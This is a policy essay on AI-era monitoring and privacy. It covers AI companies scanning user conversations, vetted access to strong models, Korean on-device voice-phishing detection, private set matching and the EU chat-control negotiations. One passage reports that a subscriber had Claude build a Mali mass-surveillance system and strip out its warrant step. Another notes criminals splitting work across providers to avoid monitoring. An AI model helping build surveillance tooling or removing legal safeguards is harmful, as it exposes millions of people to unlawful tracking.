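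Milder responses could cover part of the gap. OpenAI already notifies some parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, without showing them the conversation. In April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact whom it could alert. If the alarm is false, a friend's call to ask what is wrong does very little harm. The trusted-contact option works only for users who choose a contact, and people planning an attack probably won't.

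### Who may use the strongest models

In biology, reading the conversation may not reveal the danger. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals, with the declared aim of developing new painkillers and antidepressants. But the same catalogue could also help someone design a paralyzing agent. Anthropic's classifier let the work through by design, because it targets known mass-casualty weapons. The company concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a researcher's intent in such fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through "trusted user programs".

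Some AI companies check who their customers are. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1, which is especially capable in biology and cybersecurity, to organizations it has vetted. In February 2026, OpenAI started a program that lets individual security specialists verify their identity to get fewer refusals.

This is a know-your-customer rule, like the one the FCC is considering for phones, but it affects far fewer people because almost everyone needs a phone and hardly anyone needs help with virology. Someone who fails the check can still use an ordinary model for everything else. But the consequences can be serious for the few who do need access. A university hospital can easily show that it is legitimate, while a self-taught security researcher working in her spare time has no institution to vouch for her. A scientist in a country the company does not serve can't apply at all. Anthropic banned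 the venom researcher for working from such a country, and its report contains no accusation that the researcher planned to hurt anyone.

An AI company decides, under its terms of service, what counts as legitimate use. Forrester writes that Anthropic sets its limits "without any real public governance structure", although they affect research and security teams around the world. A refused applicant can ask the company to reconsider or can apply to a competitor. Governments make comparable decisions when they license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. They do so under published rules, and in many countries a laboratory can challenge a refusal before a court or tribunal.

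### Models that nobody watches

This monitoring covers only what runs on the company's own servers. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, the developer can't see the prompts and has no account to ban.

Anthropic's report describes how one subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system covered all three mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards, collecting call records, text messages and voice calls. It could recognize people by voice after they changed SIM cards and match them against the national biometric register. An AI model would write a dossier on the owner of any phone number, and the subscriber had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. Anthropic noticed and banned the account, but the ban did not stop the finished system because it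 ran on models installed on local machines.

Anthropic found a government's mass surveillance system only because it monitored its own users, but the discovery came too late to help anyone with a SIM card in Mali.

The limit matters more as open models improve. If they trail the best closed models by only a few months, as Saxe estimates, monitoring the closed ones delays the spread of each new ability by about that long. For voice cloning, that delay is already over, because free programs can clone a voice well enough to fool a parent.

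Many criminals still use monitored models. The dating-app studio paid for Claude, presumably because it was better or more convenient than running its own model for thousands of simultaneous conversations. Monitoring will catch people like this as long as hosted models are clearly better. Some criminals also divide their work among several companies' models, so no company sees the whole operation. OpenAI was seeing this more often by October 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI respond by sharing what they find with other AI companies and the authorities. This helps reveal more of each operation, but it also spreads information about users to companies they never dealt with.

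Governments could try to close the rest by restricting open models, but then people, including those in Mali who have good reason to want privacy, would lose the only kind of AI they can use with no one watching.

### What a few companies can see

More than a billion people now use AI, most of them through a handful of companies, but governments request little of the data those companies hold. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. One request can cover several accounts, so the number of people affected may be larger. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, about 160 times the total number of government requests. US law requires companies to report such material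 when they find it. Most of what the authorities receive from OpenAI therefore comes from the company's own automated monitoring.

Private parties can obtain conversations too. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, overriding the company's promise to erase them within 30 days. The order lasted until September. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the publishers could search them for copied articles. None of the users who wrote them was a party to the case.

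Some people do not know which company is reading their requests. Anthropic says that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One request came from a user, probably connected to the Chinese military, who had loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to study one person's movements. Anthropic could read the request, so it learned about the surveillance of someone who may never have used an AI system. Anthropic writes that AI companies will keep gaining insight into threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack".

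Anthropic has begun to search user activity deliberately. In one search, it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic selected people by where they worked, before anyone had looked at what they had asked. That is easy to defend given what some of the projects involved, but Anthropic could pick out the staff of any other employer in the same way.

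## Whether design and law can limit the watcher's power

In South Korea, phones can check calls for fraud without sending the conversation to anyone. Samsung and the three mobile carriers (SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus) offer software that does this, according to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*. The science ministry promoted all four products in February 2026, just before the Lunar New Year holiday, when it expected scams to surge. These products should come close to protecting people without giving the operator much power over them.

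### What LG Uplus's software does during a call

LG Uplus's calling app, ixi-O, works in several steps, which GSMA and Asia Business Daily describe:

1. One model picks out the parts of the call in which somebody is speaking.
2. Another turns the speech into text.
3. A small language model judges whether the conversation is probably voice phishing. LG Uplus trained it on data from real scams, which it got from the police and the National Forensic Service and stripped of identifying details.
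4. A separate detector, Anti-DeepVoice, checks whether the voice is synthetic.
5. The app also compares the voice with voiceprints of reported criminals. (A voiceprint is a set of numbers that describes how a person sounds.)
6. If the app suspects a scam, it sounds an alert and shows a message on the screen.

The audio never leaves the phone, and the app can flag human con artists as well as cloned voices.

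The other companies' products are similar, and some analyze fewer calls. Samsung's product analyzes only calls from unknown numbers. Asia Business Daily's *A.Dot Adds AI Voice Phishing Detection Feature* reports that SK Telecom's product skips calls with the user's contacts and registered businesses, and stays off until the user turns it on.

### What leaves the phone

The recording stays on the phone, but the software's conclusion can leave it. In November 2025, LG Uplus agreed to tell KB Kookmin Bank when ixi-O flags a suspicious call, or when there are signs that a customer has installed a malicious app or visited a dangerous website. Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus and KB Kookmin Bank Use AI Call App "ixi-O"* reports that the bank will watch those customers' accounts and may freeze them. The two companies will also consider working with the police, with whom LG Uplus already had a data-sharing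 agreement. LG Uplus has a similar arrangement with Woori Bank, and KT has one with K-Bank.

A message telling a bank that a customer may be talking to a scammer reveals far less than a recording, and it arrives while there is still time to stop a payment. But it also lets the bank freeze the payment, while a warning shown only to the customer would leave the decision to her. The bank might also decide that customers who keep getting scam alerts are poor risks for a loan.

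SK Telecom's app labels a number "Phishing Detection" after a suspicious call, unless the user presses "Not Voice Phishing". It then warns the user about later calls to or from that number. If the app wrongly flags a call from a user's dentist and she ignores the question, the dentist's number gets the label. That does little harm on one phone, but if a company pooled its customers' labels, the dentist might have trouble reaching any of those customers.

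In April 2026 SK Telecom added family alerts to its app, which can notify up to ten people the user has registered as guardians when it suspects a scam (OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing*). This might have helped Sharon Brightwell. The alerts give no new information to banks or the police, though they could help a controlling relative keep track of someone's calls.

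There are good reasons to connect these systems. Korean financial companies froze 102,307 accounts used for fraud in 2025, up from 57,990 in 2021, but the share of stolen money that victims got back fell from 35.9% to 26.3% because scammers often move the money before the freeze (최, *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대*, 2026). Cho Sung-mok, who heads a Korean research institute on consumer finance, wants to combine suspicious phone numbers, victims' reports, account details and unusual transactions so that banks can act before the customer pays. The business newspaper 이데일리 reported in *보이스피싱 정보 한곳에 모았더니* (2026) that pooling information about voice phishing had already prevented 66.4 billion won (about $48 million) in losses.

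Each of these links could stop some fraud. But if they all fed one database, its operator would have much of the power that on-device processing was supposed to prevent, even if the database stored no recordings.

### Fraud losses before and after

LG Uplus launched ixi-O in November 2024, and KT followed in January 2025. Official loss figures are available for the years around those dates.

| Period | Reported voice-phishing losses |
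|---|---|
| 2024 | 854.5 billion won |
| 2025 | 1,257.8 billion won |
| January to July 2025 | 776.6 billion won |
| January to July 2026 | 361.4 billion won |

Losses rose by 47% in the software's first full year, then fell. In the months to the end of September 2026, they were 57.5% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년* (이, 2026).

The rise in losses doesn't prove that the software failed, because losses might have risen even more without it. The fall is equally weak evidence that it worked. In August, 이데일리's *AI로 의심 번호 거르고 변작기 단속했더니* (2026) credited the blocking of suspicious numbers and a crackdown on devices that disguise where a call comes from. In September, 이데일리's *올 들어 보이스피싱 49% 줄어* (2026) partly credited round-the-clock reporting. A third explanation, in October, credited the suspension of suspicious accounts and new powers to confiscate criminals'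 money. All of these could have helped, and national totals can't separate their effects from those of warnings on phones.

The companies' own estimates of the losses they prevented are worse evidence. GSMA's *LG Uplus* repeats the company's estimate that Anti-DeepVoice prevented 290 billion won in losses, apparently from about 5,500 calls it flagged in its first month. That is about 53 million won per call, close to the average loss per victim in 2025, so LG Uplus seems to have assumed that every flagged call was a scam that would otherwise have succeeded. For comparison, the whole country was losing about 107 billion won a month in the first half of 2025.

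A randomized trial would give a much better answer. South Korea had roughly 23,000 scam victims in 2025, or about 450 per million people, judging by the total and average losses. Suppose Samsung turned its warnings on for one million randomly chosen customers and waited a year before doing the same for another million. The second group would have about 450 victims while it waited. If the warnings prevented a quarter of scams, the first group would have about 340. That difference is around four times what chance would typically produce, so Samsung could detect it easily.

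### Learning one fact without seeing the rest

On-device scam detection is an example of what Andrew Trask and colleagues call "structured transparency" in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They start from the problem that anyone who receives a copy of information can reuse it, and people often have to share more than the recipient needs. For example, a woman who shows her driver's license to prove her age also reveals her address. Structured transparency means arranging the exchange so that the recipient learns the permitted fact and as little else as possible. Clio, which gives summaries of groups of conversations to Anthropic's staff, is a partial example.

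Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which LG Uplus's system meets to very different degrees:

- **Input privacy** means that software can analyze the data without anyone else seeing it. Keeping the audio on the phone achieves this.
- **Output privacy** means that the recipient can't work backward from the answer to the data. An alert on the customer's own screen raises no such problem, but a stream of alerts to a bank might reveal a lot about her.
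- **Input verification** means that the recipient can trust the data. The bank has to trust that the alert came from a real call.
- **Output verification** means that people can check that the software did only what everyone agreed to. A customer cannot easily check this.
- **Flow governance** concerns who can change the rules. LG Uplus can change its app with an update.

Cryptography can provide some of these protections even when two organizations have to compare their records. Suppose the police keep a secret list of accounts that scammers use, and a bank wants to check a payee against it. The police shouldn't learn whom the bank's customers pay, and the bank shouldn't get the whole list. Private matching can meet both requirements. In the following toy version, each account is a small number, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

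1. The police list contains accounts 3 and 9. The police raise each to a secret power, 7, and give the bank the results, 2 and 4.
2. The bank wants to check account 3. It raises 3 to its own secret power, 4, and sends the police the result, 12.
3. The police raise 12 to their secret power and send back 16.
4. The bank cancels its own secret power by raising 16 to the power of 3, which gives 2. Because 2 is one of the police's results, the account is on the list.

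The last step works because 4 × 3 = 12, and in this small system raising an account number to the twelfth power gives the same number back. The police saw only the number 12, which could have come from a different account and a different secret power. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secrets.

This protection would be useful in South Korea. 최 reports that people and financial institutions looked up fraud information on one private platform, The Cheat, 5.06 billion times in 2025. In an ordinary lookup, the service's operator could see which accounts people are about to pay.

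Private matching has drawbacks, though. If each scrambled entry takes 32 bytes, a list of a million accounts is 32 megabytes, and the bank has to update it whenever the police add an account. A dishonest bank could reconstruct the list by testing every possible account number, so the police would have to limit the number of checks. The police also wouldn't learn that a victim was about to pay unless the bank told them.

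The bank can't tell why an account is on the list. If the police added an opposition party's account, the method would work just as well, and the bank might start blocking donations to the party.

### Who controls the list

Hal Abelson and thirteen other security researchers raise this problem in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021). They were responding to Apple's plan for iPhones to compare photos with fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to iCloud. Checking content on the user's own device is called client-side scanning. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in 2022.

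Abelson and colleagues argue that a scanner searches for whatever is on its list, so a government could make it look for protest leaflets by changing the list. The phone's owner would not notice, because the list contains digital fingerprints, not pictures. Encryption would not protect the owner, because the phone checks messages before encrypting them. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026) summarizes their view that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. Criminals could also study the scanner on their own phones to learn how to evade it.

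The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child protection organization, replies that matching pictures against a list of known images works, is already in use and respects privacy. The operator doesn't have to learn anything about pictures that don't match, but this protects users only as long as the list contains what the operator says it does.

In South Korea, the criminals' voiceprints are a list of this kind. Suppose somebody secretly added a union organizer's voice. If the phone only warned its owner, she would see a scam alert whenever the organizer called and would probably realize that something was wrong. The person who added the voice would learn nothing. But if the phone sent its alerts to the police, they would learn who talks to the organizer, and an update could remove the on-screen warning. Control of the list is therefore much more dangerous when the results leave the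 phone, which is a good reason to be wary of links to banks and the police even when they carry no audio.

A longer list also causes more false alarms. Suppose a comparison with one voiceprint wrongly matches an innocent caller one time in a million. With 1,000 voiceprints on the list, the app would wrongly flag about 0.1% of the calls it checks, and with 10,000 it would wrongly flag about 1%.

### The European dispute over message scanning

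The European Union has debated for years who may scan private messages and for what purpose. EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so messaging companies need an exemption to search them for child sexual abuse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed extending these searches to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can read. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control".

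The exemption in force at the time was temporary, and the European Parliament refused to extend it on March 26, 2026, by 311 votes to 228. It expired on April 3 (eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*). Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, had warned that a lapse would harm investigations (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*). In July the Parliament accepted a new exemption after amending the articles that set its scope (Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026)). It lasts until April 3, 2028, and encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt from scanning (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)).

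The new EU law, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), contains many of the safeguards that critics of monitoring ask for. Companies that use the exemption may scan only to find child sexual abuse, and may not scan audio. Software that scans text may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what the message means. Before a company reports suspected grooming, or an image that nobody has previously identified as abuse, a person must confirm the suspicion. The company must delete the data within 12 months.

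Negotiators are still arguing about the permanent law. The Parliament wants searches to target particular users, with a judge's approval, and to cover only known images. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for new images and grooming as well. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that the governments' negotiators have no mandate to accept the Parliament's model for private messages. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a sixth round of talks on September 29 ended without agreement on the issue.

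The governments' best argument is that targeted searches can find only people whom the police already suspect, and many abusers first come to their attention through scanning. The Parliament's best argument comes from Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens and says any law permitting mass surveillance would fail in court (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). She has some precedent, because in 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that required phone companies to store records of everyone's calls. Scanning messages, by contrast, is voluntary for companies, but the German Bar Association says this doesn't make mass surveillance without suspicion compatible with the rule of law.

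Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the rules on voluntary scanning. In late November, a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, removed the explicit protection for these messages. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) quotes the bar association's warning that this could open the way to client-side scanning. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The governments' ambassadors met on December 2, and the next round of talks with the Parliament is due on December 8.

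The Irish proposal would remove a legal obstacle to scanning messages on WhatsApp or Signal, but would not force either service to scan. A government could then press a company to scan "voluntarily". If the talks fail, the temporary law and its protection of encrypted messages will stay in force until 2028.

### What each legal limit can stop

Legal safeguards prevent different abuses, and different people have the power to weaken them.

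| Limit | Abuse it can stop | Who could remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | Using anti-fraud data to investigate something else | Legislators, by adding purposes; police, by ignoring it |
| Warrant | Searching a person's data without evidence | Legislators; agencies that buy the data instead |
| Expiry date | A temporary power becoming permanent by default | Legislators, by renewing it |
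| Independent audit | Secret changes to the list or the software | The operator, by refusing access; a government, by declaring the system secret |
| Published error rates | Freezing accounts or reporting people because of an unreliable detector | The operator, by choosing a flattering measure |
| Appeal | Mistakes that nobody corrects | The operator, by responding slowly or not at all |
| Several operators | One company dictating terms to everyone | A government, by making them share one system; the companies, by merging |

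**Purpose limits** have a mixed record, and they work best when the operator also lacks the data needed to break them. In Singapore, ministers promised in 2020 that the government would use data from its Covid contact-tracing app only to trace contacts. In January 2021 the government admitted that police could obtain the data under existing law, and soon afterward it passed a law restricting police use of the data to serious crimes. German law already barred police from using contact-tracing data, but in 2021 police in Mainz used data from an app called Luca to find 21 possible witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant. Germany's official Covid app offered better protection because it warned people through their phones without keeping a central list of names, so police had no list to request.

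**Warrants** make investigators justify each search to somebody outside their agency. Pervasive monitoring does not fit this model, because the software searches everyone before there is any evidence against them. A judge who hears only the government's side may also approve too much. A secret American court repeatedly authorized the bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden revealed, and kept renewing it after the leak until Congress ended the program. Warrants are much more useful after the software raises an alert, when the police want to know whom it concerns. But officials who can buy the same information don't need a warrant, and in a badly designed system an engineer can remove the warrant step, as in the software built for Mali's intelligence service.

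**Expiry dates** were tested when the European exemption lapsed in April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning (Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*). The expiry left the companies on uncertain legal ground but did not stop the monitoring. It also gave the Parliament bargaining power, because the governments needed its consent for a new exemption. A system that shuts down unless somebody renews it would offer stronger protection than a date in a law.

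**An independent audit** is the most direct answer to Abelson and colleagues, but only if the auditors can see what the list entries stand for. An auditor could check a criminal's voiceprint against the case file it came from. Images of abuse are harder to check because very few people may legally possess them. Apple planned to use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child protection organizations in different countries, so that no single government could add one, though two governments could cooperate to corrupt both organizations. Apple also planned to publish a code that would let users verify that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. This would have prevented Apple from secretly giving one dissident's phone a different list, but not from giving everyone a bad one.

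**Published error rates** are useful only if the operator has to publish the right ones. LG Uplus reports 95% accuracy, which could describe almost any level of performance. If one call in 10,000 is a scam, software that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. KT's published accuracy leaves out missed scams. The new European law is better because it makes companies publish, on a standard form, the number and rate of false positives for each technology. The first reports are due in early 2027. A regulator still has to check them, since the companies count their own mistakes.

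**Appeals** can correct an error only after it has harmed someone and that person has found out. When European companies remove content, block an account or suspend a service, they must tell the user how to complain. That duty does not apply when a company only reports someone to the police, and that person may not learn of the report until officers arrive. For anti-fraud systems, the speed of an appeal matters as much as the right to one, as the Thai vendors found when their accounts were frozen. Appeals do very little against deliberate political surveillance, because its targets usually don't know about it.

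**Several competing operators** allow people to leave one they distrust. South Koreans have four to choose from, and KT's app works on Android phones from any carrier. But competition does not always favor restraint. When Anthropic refused to drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Competition also protects customers less if all the companies depend on the same list. If the police supplied every carrier's voiceprints, a customer who switched from LG Uplus to KT would still have an app that searched for the same people.
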